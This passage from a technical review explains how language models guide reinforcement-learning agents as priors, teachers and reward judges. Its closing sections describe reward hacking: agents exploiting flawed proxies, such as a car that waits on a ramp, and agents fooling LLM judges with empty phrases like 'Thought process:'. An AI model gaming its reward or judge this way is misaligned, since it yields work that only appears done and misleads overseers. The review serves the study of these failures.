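|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Two-legged walker | 3,640 | 3,804 | 3,957 | 4,206 |
| Four-legged robot | 5,865 | 6,024 | 6,102 | 6,250 |

The gains on the simulated robots are modest, at 16 and 7 per cent for the combined version. The rewards helped more than the actions on every task, but they are plain bonuses, so they may change which policy is best. The table of actions gives the LLM complete control in the listed states, so the agent can't reject a bad suggestion there as it could under a KL penalty with a small α. The table also has to treat nearby states as equal, because a robot with continuous joint angles will seldom be in exactly the same state twice.

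### From phrases to movements

Yan and colleagues worked only with text games that have a finite list of actions. *LaGO* extends policy priors to robots whose states and actions are numbers. It adds small networks to Llama 2 7B to convert these numbers into the model's internal representation, along with a new output that predicts the next action. It trains these additions on expert demonstrations, then freezes the combined model and uses it as a prior for a separate agent with only about 57,000 parameters.

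The agent trains on its ordinary objective plus a penalty with weight β. When there is a fixed list of actions, the penalty is

−β log π(a_K|s)

where a_K is the action that the prior predicts. This measures divergence in the opposite direction from the KL formula above. It penalises the agent for neglecting the prior's action, whereas the earlier penalty was for taking actions that the prior considers unlikely. Suppose the prior always predicts the worse action in the two-action example, and let x be the agent's probability of taking the better one. The agent then maximises 1 + x + β log(1 − x), and the solution is x = 1 − β. With β at 0.1, it takes the better action 90 per cent of the time, although the prior never suggests it. Under the earlier penalty it would never take it.

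With this guidance, average success rose from 15.1 to 27.2 per cent on a ball-arranging task and from 2.7 to 15.2 per cent on a set of robot-arm tasks. Most of the improvement on the arm tasks came on those the demonstrations covered. On the hardest new tasks, success rose only from 0.5 to 5.8 per cent. The unguided agent had no access to the demonstrations, so it is impossible to tell from this comparison how much of the benefit came from the LLM's general knowledge.

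The quality of the prior made a clear difference. When the researchers replaced Llama 2 with a model about a sixth of its size, the agent sometimes did worse than with no guidance. Even with Llama 2 as its prior, the agent did worse than Llama 2 did when controlling the robot directly. That isn't surprising, because the agent was much smaller, which also makes it much faster to run.

### Slow answers and unfamiliar environments

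Response time matters because a robot or a game may keep running while the model computes its answer. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a model that takes t seconds to respond delays a robot running at f steps per second by roughly t × f + 1 steps. A half-second response at 20 steps per second would arrive about 11 steps late. In *Reflex First, Reflect Later*, Zheng, Mao and colleagues (2025) let simulated time continue while an LLM computed, and found that this substantially changed agents' performance. Many published scores don't include this effect, because game tests often pause until the model has answered (*The World Won't Wait*, 2026).

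A simulator can usually pause while the LLM responds, so a slow LLM makes training longer and more expensive but doesn't reduce accuracy. The added time and expense can still be prohibitive. Tan and colleagues note that training on simulated robots often takes more than a million episodes, so a single one-second call per episode would add over 11 days.

After training, the agents in *LaGO* and GFlan-Prior can act without the larger LLM, but DQN-Prior still needs new proposals at every step. *Program Distillation* (2026) lists several ways to reduce the delay from calling an LLM, such as leaving fast movements to a simpler controller or turning the LLM's abilities into a program that runs without it. The policy that Claude wrote for Kadkol and Wong is such a program.

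A faster LLM would still lack experience of the environment, a problem that *PriorZero* (Xiong, Pu and colleagues, 2026) calls the *prior–dynamics mismatch*. The system therefore trains a *world model*, a network that predicts the results of actions, and uses it to search several moves ahead. The LLM influences only the first move of each search, where the system averages the LLM's action probabilities with those of the agent's own policy. Averaging only halves the weight of an action to which the LLM gives zero probability, whereas multiplying would rule it out.

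In one text adventure, the agent kept walking into a closet and back out. The world model still favoured the closet, but the LLM put most of its probability on going west to the hallway, which helped break the loop. Xiong and colleagues also tested, on only two games, a version in which the LLM never changed. The fixed LLM helped early in training but later limited the agent, whose performance levelled off below that of the full system, which periodically retrains the LLM using the world model's estimates.

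## How the agent comes to do better than the language model

In PriorZero, a fixed LLM helped the agent early in training but limited it later. Most methods therefore reduce the guide's influence as the agent improves, which researchers call *annealing*. Researchers developed the main techniques before LLM guides existed and first tested them with ordinary trained policies as guides.

### Fading out the imitation

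Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues (2018), in *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a small trained agent to guide a larger one through 30 tasks in a simulated 3D world, including mazes and laser tag. The larger agent plays for itself, so it can reach situations that the guide never would. In each situation, training compares its action probabilities with the guide's and minimises

L = L_RL − λ Σₐ π_guide(a|s) log π_agent(a|s)

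L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss, which falls as the agent earns more reward. The rest is the penalty from *LaGO*, weighted by λ and written for a guide that may spread its probability over several actions.

If the guide in the two-action example always takes the worse action, the agent's best probability of taking the better one is again 1 − λ, or zero if λ is 1 or more. Reducing λ to zero therefore removes the guide's mistake from the policy the agent is trained toward.

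The table gives average scores across the 30 tasks, where 100 is human performance.

| Training | Score after 1 billion frames | Score after 10 billion frames |
|---|---|---|
| The guide (small network) | 21.6 | 39.7 |
| Large agent, no guide | 31.1 | 51.9 |
| λ stays at 1 | 40.0 | 41.2 |
| λ falls from 1 to 0 over 2 billion frames | 40.1 | 60.8 |
| λ falls from 1 to 0 over 4 billion frames | 39.9 | 53.1 |
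| λ falls from 2 to 0 over 4 billion frames | 39.2 | 50.3 |

After one billion frames, the four guided agents have almost identical scores, which don't predict their final results. By the end of training, the agent with constant guidance scores only slightly higher than its guide, and the agent with the strongest guidance in the table scores slightly lower than the agent that never had a guide.

The large agent would have beaten its guide without help, because it has a much bigger network. The guide helps it learn faster and score higher than the 51.9 it reaches alone. Schmitt and colleagues also let an automatic search adjust λ during training. That agent finished at 56.9 and reached a score of 30 in about a seventh of the frames that the unguided agent needed.

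In another experiment, the agent had a separate specialist guide for each task and scored 73.8. One specialist had learned nothing about laser tag against a single opponent, because it met the opponent too rarely to earn any reward. The search soon cut that guide's weight to zero. The agent still mastered the task, using skills from the version with three opponents.

### Letting the guide play the opening

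In *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022), the guide plays the first part of each episode, then the agent takes over and learns from the reward, with no imitation penalty.

```
h = nearly the whole episode

repeat:
    the guide plays steps 1 to h
    the agent plays the remaining steps
    train the agent on the reward
    if the pair's average score reaches a threshold:
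        if h = 0: stop
        reduce h
```

A combination lock shows why this helps. Suppose the lock has 20 steps with two choices at each, and one wrong choice ends the attempt. An agent that guesses at random opens it about once in a million attempts. A guide that chooses correctly 90 per cent of the time reaches the last step in about one attempt in seven, and the agent then has to learn only the final choice. Once it has, the guide stops one step earlier, and this repeats until the agent makes every choice itself. The guide alone would open the lock in 12 per cent of attempts, but the trained agent can open it every time.

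Uchendu and colleagues proved a general version of this. The amount of practice that simple exploration methods need can grow exponentially with the length of the task, but with a suitable guide it grows only polynomially. The guide has to reach the situations that the best policy would reach, though it may take poor actions there.

They tested the method on a simulated robot arm that had to lift any object from a table. The guide, a network trained to copy 20 demonstrations, succeeded 19 per cent of the time. QT-Opt, an established reinforcement-learning algorithm, never succeeded alone, even with the same demonstrations in its training data. When the guide made the first moves, QT-Opt succeeded 91 per cent of the time. With 200 demonstrations or more, QT-Opt did about as well without the guide. On a harder task, where the arm had to lift one particular object, the guide succeeded 5 per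 cent of the time, QT-Opt alone 29 per cent and the combination 54 per cent.

Choosing the handover point at random in every episode gave similar final results, although learning was slower at first. Good starting positions therefore seem to matter more than moving the handover point gradually. A bad guide can still waste a lot of time. If it stands still in a maze, the agent keeps starting from the entrance with fewer steps left, and may learn more slowly than it would by exploring at random.

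### An LLM as the temporary teacher

*Large Language Model as a Policy Teacher for Training Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2023) uses the fading penalty with an LLM as the teacher. Its system, LLM4Teach, gives the LLM a short description of what the agent can see and a list of ready-made skills, such as "explore" and "pick up". The system repeats the same query several times to estimate how likely the LLM is to choose each skill, then converts these estimates into probabilities for single movements. The agent learns from those probabilities under the same kind of loss as in Kickstarting.

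In four grid-world tasks with keys and doors, λ fell from 10 to 0.1 over the first 1,000 training rounds, stayed at 0.1 for another 1,000 and then dropped to zero. The fifth task involved a simulated household robot. The table shows final success rates.

| Task | LLM alone | Agent taught by LLM | Agent with the same skills, no LLM | Plain agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the key and open the door | 100% | 96% | 96% | 10% |
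| The same, with lava in the room | 55% | 91% | 85% | 5% |
| Choose the key that matches the door | 47% | 94% | 96% | 7% |
| Two possible exits | 37% | 93% | 98% | 2% |
| Walk to a table and pick up an object | 62% | 69% | 12% | 0% |

On the three harder grid tasks, the agent clearly became more skilled than the LLM. For example, when the LLM's description mentioned a red key, a blue key and a blue door, the LLM might suggest the red key, but the agent learned from experience that only the blue key worked. The robot's 7-point lead over the LLM is less certain, since a difference of that size could easily be chance in 100 test runs.

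The agent in the third column, which learned to combine the same skills without an LLM, did slightly better on two tasks but needed more than 10,000 training rounds. On those tasks the LLM mainly saved time. It mattered much more for the household robot, where agents without it rarely succeeded.

On the task with matching keys, Zhou and colleagues tried several schedules for reducing the teacher's influence, and only the one that ended with a long phase of weak influence worked. A steady decline to zero failed, although it had worked well in Kickstarting. They suggest that the agent's behaviour becomes unstable for a while after the teacher's guidance ends, and that the weak phase prepares the agent for this.

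Another option is to give the agent help only when it is uncertain. *Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy* (Bonetta, Merler and colleagues, 2026) describes SAGE, which measures how evenly the agent spreads its probability over the available actions. If the spread is above a threshold, a vision-language model chooses the action and the agent learns to copy it. Otherwise the agent chooses for itself and learns from the reward. As the agent becomes more confident, it gets help less often. In six small test environments, SAGE consulted the model on 1 to 13 per cent of training steps, and never after training.

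The results for four of them show both success and failure. Each figure is the average of the best scores from three runs.

| Task | Vision-language model alone | Unguided agent | Agent trained with SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match five cards in a row by suit | 0.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Go to the named door | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Fetch the named object | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Cross a gap in the lava | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.69 |

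The card game gives a reward only for five correct choices in a row. The model never managed this alone, but its advice was good enough for the agent to learn to do it every time. In the lava task, the agent didn't need a guide, and the advice hindered it.

A language model's own score on a task is a poor measure of how well it will guide an agent. In an arithmetic game where the best possible score was 10, Gemma 3 scored −3.4 playing alone and Qwen 3.5 scored 0.2. Yet agents guided by Gemma reached 10, while those guided by Qwen stayed at 0. Random advice never beat having no guide, so even a low-scoring model's advice must contain some information about the task to be useful.

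### Paying less for answers reached with help

A guide can also leave an agent dependent on help. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *SocraticPO*, using a small language model, Qwen3-4B, as the agent. The agent answers a science question, and if the answer is wrong, a larger model explains the mistake and the agent tries again. If a corrected answer earned full reward, the agent would have little incentive to answer correctly the first time.

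SocraticPO therefore gives an unaided correct answer a reward of 1, and a corrected answer the average reward of all earlier attempts in the batch. Suppose the agent answers six of ten questions correctly, then two of the other four after a hint. The six earn 1 each and the two earn 0.6 each, so the average over all 14 attempts is 7.2/14, or 0.51. Training reinforces an answer according to how far its reward is above that average. The margin is 0.49 for an unaided answer and 0.09 for a corrected one, so the agent still learns from corrected answers, but unaided ones count more than five times as much.

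On four sets of university-level science questions, average accuracy was 73.9 per cent with ordinary reinforcement learning and 76.2 per cent with SocraticPO. When Liu and colleagues gave full reward for corrected answers, accuracy fell to 70.6 per cent, lower than with no teacher. Under full reward, accuracy was higher, at 71.9 per cent, when the teacher was no larger than the agent, apparently because better hints were easier for the agent to rely on.

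Giving the teacher the correct answers also usually made the agent worse, probably because the hints then gave too much away. The researchers did not report the score of the teacher, a larger model, so the experiment shows how an agent can avoid depending on its teacher but not whether the agent surpassed it.

### AlphaProof and a reward that doesn't depend on opinion

In all these experiments, the agent could correct its guide's mistakes because its reward did not come from the guide. The blue door opens only with the blue key, whatever the LLM recommends. The agent also has to keep trying actions the guide would not choose, and practise enough to learn which ones work. Kickstarting encouraged this exploration with a small bonus for varied choices.

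AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for proving mathematical theorems, met these conditions on a very large scale. It writes proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a small trusted program checks every logical step. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes its training.

The agent is a network with 3 billion parameters. It first learned to predict text from about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then to imitate about 300,000 single steps from human-written proofs. After that it learned by trial and error. At each point, the network suggests steps and estimates how hard the rest of the proof will be, and a search program explores the most promising branches. Each step lowers the score by 1 point, so shorter proofs score higher.

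Trial and error needs problems to work on, and few existed in Lean. A version of Google's Gemini translated about a million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million formal ones. (Silver and Sutton, who argue for rewards grounded in the environment, describe the same project as a hundred thousand human proofs followed by a hundred million generated ones. The paper's 80 million are problems for the agent to attempt, and it solved only some of them.)

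The LLM may have mistranslated many problems, which would have changed what the agent practised on but would not have caused Lean to accept invalid proofs. A mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that the agent can try to prove or disprove, and Lean still checks the result correctly.

This stage used about 80,000 days of processor time, equivalent to 4,000 chips running for 20 days. Afterwards, the agent solved far more of the problems outside its training set than the network that had only imitated human proofs. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest in the competition. Together with a separate geometry system, it scored at silver-medal level, although it needed days of computation.

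For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trained on variants of the problem it was trying to solve, such as simpler or more general versions. On two sets of competition problems, this raised the share it solved by 15 percentage points over a 12-hour search. The agent could therefore keep improving on a problem without being given a proof.

### Actions that the agent never learns to try

A correct reward is no use for an action that the agent never takes. Consider an agent that chooses between two actions by adjusting one number z, where p, the probability of the better action, is 1/(1 + e^−z). Its expected reward changes with z at the rate

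p(1 − p) × (difference in value between the actions)

If the difference is 1, the rate is 0.25 when p is one half, about 0.01 when p is 1 per cent, and about one in a million when p is one in a million. The agent learns most slowly when it is most confident in the worse action, even though the difference is the same in each case.

The same formula applies whether the LLM gave the better action a low probability at the start or the agent abandoned it too soon. Bonetta and colleagues point out that copying a wrong suggestion makes the agent more confident in it. SAGE then stops asking for help in similar situations, even though the agent still needs it. The researchers tried to prevent this by making the agent copy an action more strongly when it seemed to lead to high reward, but found no consistent benefit. Reward estimates are unreliable until the agent has succeeded at least a few times.

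Good guidance can get an agent past this point. Bonetta and colleagues replaced the vision-language model with a rule-based teacher and trained for five million steps, 50 times as many as before. Even with this much training, unguided agents scored almost nothing in three of the six environments, while the guided agents were nearly perfect.

Guidance that continues too long can hold back language models, just as it held back the agents in Kickstarting. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher-Guided Policy Optimization for On-Policy Reasoning Distillation under Large Policy Divergence*, trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with a larger model as its guide. The smaller model averaged 43.4 on six sets of problems with reinforcement learning alone, 44.1 with constant guidance and 45.6 with guidance that faded to zero. The best schedule ended the guidance about two-thirds of the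 way through training. These results support fading the guidance, but they don't show an agent surpassing its guide, which scored 68.6.

The direction of the penalty also mattered. The team's method raises the probability of the word the guide would write next. A rival method lowers the probability of words to which the guide assigns a low probability, as the KL-regularised formula for policy priors does. Combined with reinforcement learning, the rival method scored 41.7, worse than no guidance. When the two models write very differently, such a penalty penalises much of what the agent writes without indicating a better alternative.

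### Can reinforcement learning take a language model beyond its starting point?

When the agent is itself a language model, its starting policy, called the *base model*, can already produce a very wide range of answers. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches the model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

Both sides rely on a measure called *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. To estimate it, researchers sample n answers, count the number c that are correct, and calculate

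pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n, so the fraction is the chance that k answers picked at random are all wrong.

In a hypothetical test with two problems, the base model has a 10 per cent chance of solving each one on any attempt. After training, the model always solves one problem and never the other.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
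|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 7 | 52% | 50% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 50% |

The trained model is much better for a user who wants one answer, but it can no longer solve one of the problems.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models at mathematics, programming and visual reasoning when each had one attempt, but worse when each had many. The researchers concluded that current reinforcement-learning methods mostly make a model more likely to give answers that the base model could already produce, but that learning from a stronger model's answers did extend what a model could solve.

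*ProRL* (2025), from Nvidia, reached the opposite conclusion after training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer, over 2,000 steps, on a wide mix of tasks. Training included a KL penalty, but the researchers periodically replaced the reference policy with a recent copy of the trained model, so the penalty stopped pulling the model back towards the original. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the base model failed on every attempt. The gains were largest where the base model had been weakest. On some mathematics tests where the base model was already strong, the trained model improved little or even did worse at high k.

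These findings conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. Training can narrow a model's range on familiar kinds of problem and still extend it on unfamiliar ones, especially if training runs longer and the reference policy is updated.

Pass@k also has limits as a test of ability. Random guessing on a four-option question gives at least one correct answer in ten attempts 94 per cent of the time. Since a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, even an untrained model would solve everything with unlimited attempts. The claim that training goes "beyond the base model" therefore makes sense only for a stated number of attempts.

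AlphaProof provides a comparable test, in which the amount of search takes the place of k. After training, it solved about 30 per cent of past Olympiad problems with only 300 search steps per problem. According to Hubert and colleagues, earlier versions could not reach that level even with vastly more search. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can do more than make existing abilities reliable, at least when it has an exact checker and millions of problems to train on. However, search steps are not independent attempts, so the result doesn't directly contradict Yue and colleagues.

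Results from 2026 suggest that outside information helps where more attempts don't. The SocraticPO team measured 76.2 per cent accuracy with hints from the larger model and 70.6 per cent when they replaced the hints with a fixed instruction to try again. The mathematics model that Liu, Jiao and colleagues trained also did better with a fading guide than with reinforcement learning alone. Both comparisons fit the finding by Yue and colleagues that a stronger model can extend a weaker one's abilities, but they measure accuracy on single attempts, so they don't show whether the trained models can solve problems that their base models couldn't solve in many attempts.

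### When the agent and the LLM disagree

An agent that surpasses the LLM guiding it will sometimes take actions that the LLM rates as wrong. Early in training, such a disagreement is a useful warning that the agent may be making a mistake. Suppose that each decision has two options, that the LLM picks the right one 80 per cent of the time, and that its mistakes are unrelated to the agent's. While the agent is right only half the time, the LLM is right in 80 per cent of their disagreements.

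Now suppose that the agent improves until it is right 95 per cent of the time. The agent and the LLM then disagree on 23 per cent of decisions, and the LLM is right in only 17 per cent of those cases. A supervisor who always sided with the LLM would make the outcome worse in about five out of six disagreements. But always siding with the agent would mean missing every mistake that the LLM had caught, and the disagreement alone doesn't show which of the two is right in a given case.

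An independent check can show whether an unfamiliar solution is better or an exploit. Lean can check a proof however strange its steps look, and a game can check whether a door has opened. But if a task has no such check, the LLM's judgement may be the only reward available, and a better solution can look as wrong to the LLM as an exploit does. People could tell that AlphaGo's Move 37 wasn't a mistake like the boat's circling because AlphaGo won its game and the boat never finished the race.

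## Reward hacking when the reward comes from a language model

When an LLM's score is the only reward, training moves the agent towards whatever scores highest, even if the score is wrong. Suppose an LLM rates 10,000 behaviours from 0 to 10 and gets all of them right except one, a worthless behaviour that it gives a 10. The best of the others scores 9. A test on 100 behaviours chosen at random would miss the mistake 99 times out of 100, but an agent that searches thoroughly will find the worthless behaviour and repeat it every time.

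Many errors do less harm than this. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) consider a proxy that equals the true reward plus independent random noise. If the noise and the true reward are normally distributed with the same spread, the true reward rises on average half as much as the proxy, but it never falls. It can fall if the errors are worst among the behaviours that score highest.

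*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect such errors. It describes every reward as a compression of what people want, in which very different behaviours can receive the same score. A flawed judge may give a valid proof and a fabricated one equal marks, and because the fabricated one is easier to produce, an agent trained to raise its score will tend to shift towards fabrication.

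### How rarely a proxy is safe

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give an exact definition. Let J be a policy's expected return. A proxy is *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

So switching from π to π′ raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable.

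"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each cleaned room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms, but lower on the true reward. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it ignores the kitchen, because no choice of rooms scores higher on this proxy and lower on the true reward than another choice.

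That holds only while the robot has to pick a fixed set of rooms. Suppose it can also choose at random. A policy that cleans the kitchen every day and the attic with probability 0.9 averages 0.9 a day on the proxy reward and 1.9 on the true reward. A policy that cleans only the attic gets 1 on both. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy reward but nearly halves the true reward.

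Skalse and colleagues proved that when the agent can use any policy, including randomised ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy doesn't change this result. Potential-based shaping is safe because it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. If the agent has to choose from a finite list of policies, a useful unhackable proxy always exists, but designers still have to find it.

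The definition is so strict that a single badly ranked pair makes a proxy hackable, even if no training run would ever encounter it. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward will not necessarily be hacked. The theorem rules out a general guarantee for LLM-written rewards and LLM judges, but only experiments can show how often they go wrong.

### More capable agents and flawed rewards

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), an early study of reward hacking, tested nine flawed rewards in simulations of traffic, pandemic policy, blood-sugar control and an Atari game, using agents with networks of different sizes. Larger networks generally earned more of the flawed, or proxy, reward. In five of the nine cases they also earned less true reward, and in four of those five the behaviour changed abruptly at a certain network size.

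In one traffic simulation, the agent controls a self-driving car that has to join a highway full of human drivers. The designers want short journeys, but they reward the agent for the average speed of all the cars. Agents with small networks merged, which slowed the other cars slightly, while agents with larger networks learned to stop on the ramp and stay there.

A made-up example shows how waiting on the ramp can earn a higher reward than merging when the reward is average speed. Suppose 20 cars on the highway travel at 25 metres per second if the agent waits and at 23 if it merges. Merging gives an average of 23 across all 21 cars. Waiting gives 20 × 25 / 21, or about 23.8, even though the agent's passenger never arrives.

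Agents with small networks showed no sign of this. Checking the proxy against the true reward would often not have revealed it either, because the two were positively correlated across an agent's attempts in most of the cases Pan and colleagues examined, even after training. Longer training, finer control and more accurate observations also lowered the true reward in the one simulation where the researchers tested each.

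Greater capability did no such damage in the other four cases. One reward for the Atari game, in which the agent flies a plane, was for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more. (Some agents did find a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where nothing could hit it.)

### A curve for overoptimisation

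Gao and colleagues measured how the true reward changes as training continues. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used scores from a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. They had this model choose between pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. They then trained a language model to score well on a smaller reward model and tracked how the large one scored the answers.

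Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting policy. For reinforcement learning, the results fitted the curve

true reward = d(a − b ln d)

where a and b depend on the reward model. The table uses a = 1 and b = 0.5, and a true reward of zero means that the policy is no better than it was before training.

| d | KL divergence | True reward |
|---|---|---|
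| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2.7 | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| 5 | 25 | 0.98 |
| 7.4 | 54.6 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 100 | −1.51 |

The proxy reward meanwhile keeps rising. The curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), and the gain falls back to zero at d = e^(a/b), which is always e, or about 2.7, times as far. Larger reward models had a smaller b and almost the same a. With a = 1, lowering b from 0.5 to 0.4 would move the peak out to d = 4.5 and raise it to 1.79. More data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing.

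An agent with 6 billion parameters did not overoptimise more than one with 1.2 billion, and its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The experiment measured something different from Pan and colleagues' experiment, so the result does not necessarily contradict theirs. Gao and colleagues started from language models that could already do the task and compared them at equal distances from their starting points. Pan and colleagues compared the final behaviour of agents that had learned from scratch, and the larger ones could reach strategies that the smaller ones never found.

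A KL penalty made the agent stop earlier along the same curve, much as shorter training would have, but did not improve the curve itself. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Later work supports parts of this picture. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, though a simple quadratic in d fitted about as well. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of data to the picture. They found that the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

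√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the allowed KL divergence. Once K exceeds about ln M, moving further from the starting policy brings no benefit and risks overoptimisation. Data raises this limit very slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles ln M and so raises the possible gain by only 41 per cent.

They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter model as the standard of truth and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the results. But they selected or reweighted a fixed model's answers instead of training the model by reinforcement learning. The experiment is good evidence for the limit, but it doesn't retest how the true reward falls during training.

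### Four causes of a bad result

An agent that does badly under an LLM's reward has not necessarily hacked it. The reward may omit something the designers care about, such as how a robot should move a package. It may include the right thing but measure it wrongly, like the check Motif's agent passed by hallucinating. The LLM may lack the knowledge needed to tell a good result from a bad one. Or the agent may have failed to learn.

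The proxy reward helps to distinguish reward hacking from a failure to learn, because an agent that hacks the reward scores high and one that has learned nothing usually scores low. If the proxy reward is high but the behaviour is bad, a person can look for the cause by carefully applying the same scoring rule to the same attempt. The rule omits something if the attempt still scores well, and the original score was a mistake if it now scores badly. If a careful person with only the judge's knowledge and evidence would also have been fooled, the task is beyond the judge. These causes can occur together, but they need different remedies.

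### When reward code omits a term

Two students at Stanford tested how well LLM-written rewards track success. They had GPT-4o write rewards for two simulated robot-arm tasks, picking up and placing an object and sliding an object to a target. GPT-4o either wrote the reward in a single attempt or revised it after seeing training results, as in Eureka. The students measured each agent's success rate over 100 test episodes and the correlation between an episode's total reward and success. They also tried three safeguards.

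| Method | Pick and place: success | Pick and place: correlation | Slide: success | Slide: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward written once | 37% | 0.88 | 14% | 0.28 |
| Reward revised after training | 52% | 0.96 | 64% | 0.87 |
| Weak KL penalty | 93% | 0.72 | 58% | 0.87 |
| Lowest of three LLM rewards | 4% | 0.97 | 52% | 0.79 |
| Penalties for rough movement | 3% | 0.99 | 62% | 0.82 |

Most of the rewards tracked success well. The exception was the first reward for sliding, which was minus the distance to the target, with a small penalty for large movements and no bonus for success. If the object has to stop within 5 centimetres of the target, the distance term would be −0.06 per step for a miss at 6 centimetres and −0.04 for a hit at 4 centimetres, so the reward hardly distinguishes the two. GPT-4o's first reward for picking and placing gave 1 for being within 5 centimetres, which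 makes the same difference more than fifty times as large.

It is doubtful whether the sliding agent hacked its reward. An accurate shot would still have earned more than a near miss, so the agent had no strong incentive to miss. Without the bonus, success was probably harder to learn.

The results with safeguards are a clearer example of failure to learn. On the pick-and-place task, using the lowest of three LLM rewards or adding penalties for rough movement left the agent with almost no successes, although the rewards still correlated almost perfectly with success. Those rewards distinguished the rare successes from failures but gave the agent too little help in achieving them. The correlations are also unreliable because they rest on three or four successes in 100 episodes.

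The KL penalty pulled the agent towards another policy, which had learned from a success-only reward. On the pick-and-place task, this raised success from 52 to 93 per cent, though some of the gain may have come from what the other policy had already learned. The arm's rate of abrupt movements also rose, from 24 to 58 per cent. A penalty ten times as strong cut success to 17 per cent. On the sliding task, penalties for rough movement worked as intended, reducing the rate of abrupt movements from 14 to 5 per cent with almost no change in success.

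This is a small project, with two simulated tasks and one LLM. Larger experiments also suggest that omissions matter more on complicated tasks. When Lee and colleagues compared Eureka with Reward Design Agent, Eureka's rating for following instructions was 0.87 on the tabletop tasks but 0.47 on the longer humanoid tasks.

Hand-written rewards did worse on both sets, with ratings of 0.68 and 0.25. But agents trained with them succeeded only 8 per cent of the time on the humanoid tasks, so many of their low ratings there probably came from failing to learn.

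### When a judge measures the wrong thing

An agent can fool an LLM judge even when the judge has the correct solution. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a training run in which the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, compared an agent's answers with reference solutions. The agent's answers shrank to phrases such as "Thought process:" or "Let's solve this problem step by step." These contained no reasoning and no solution, but the judge kept rewarding them. Many other strong LLMs made the same mistake when the researchers tested them with such phrases.

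The judge had everything it needed to mark these answers wrong, so this was a measurement error. It was very easy to exploit because the agent could use the same few words for every question.

Models that judge robot videos make similar mistakes. RoboReward (Lee et al.) gives two examples from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. The model gave 5 out of 5 to a video in which a robot missed a drawer's handle and the drawer stayed closed, and 2 out of 5 to one in which the robot opened the drawer. Scattered errors like these mostly slow learning, but an agent can learn to exploit consistent ones.

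Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, found a consistent error in Robometer, another of these judges. They used Robometer's scores to fine-tune a simulated arm to open the middle one of several drawers. For comparison, they trained the same arm on the simulator's record of whether it had done the task.

| Training | Opened the right drawer | Failed and opened the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
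| Before fine-tuning | 17% | 14% |
| Robometer's scores | 27% | 25% |
| Simulator's record | 31% | 16% |

Robometer was not working, although neither the success rate alone nor its overall accuracy showed this. Given one success and one failure from the untrained arm, it scored the success higher 85 per cent of the time, but most of those failures were attempts that achieved very little. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, it scored the success higher only 54 per cent of the time, barely better than chance.

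The formula for policy priors explains why both outcomes became more common. With a KL penalty of weight α, the best policy multiplies each attempt's starting probability by exp(score/α), so any outcome that scores above the average becomes more frequent, at least when the optimisation is weak. Robometer's scores averaged 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for opening the wrong drawer and 0.32 over all attempts, so the remaining failures averaged about 0.18. If every attempt earned the average for its type and α were 0.5, the formula would give 30 per cent successes and 23 per cent wrong drawers, close to the measured results.

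The judge therefore only has to score the wrong drawer above the clumsy failures that make up most of the agent's early attempts, not above the right drawer.

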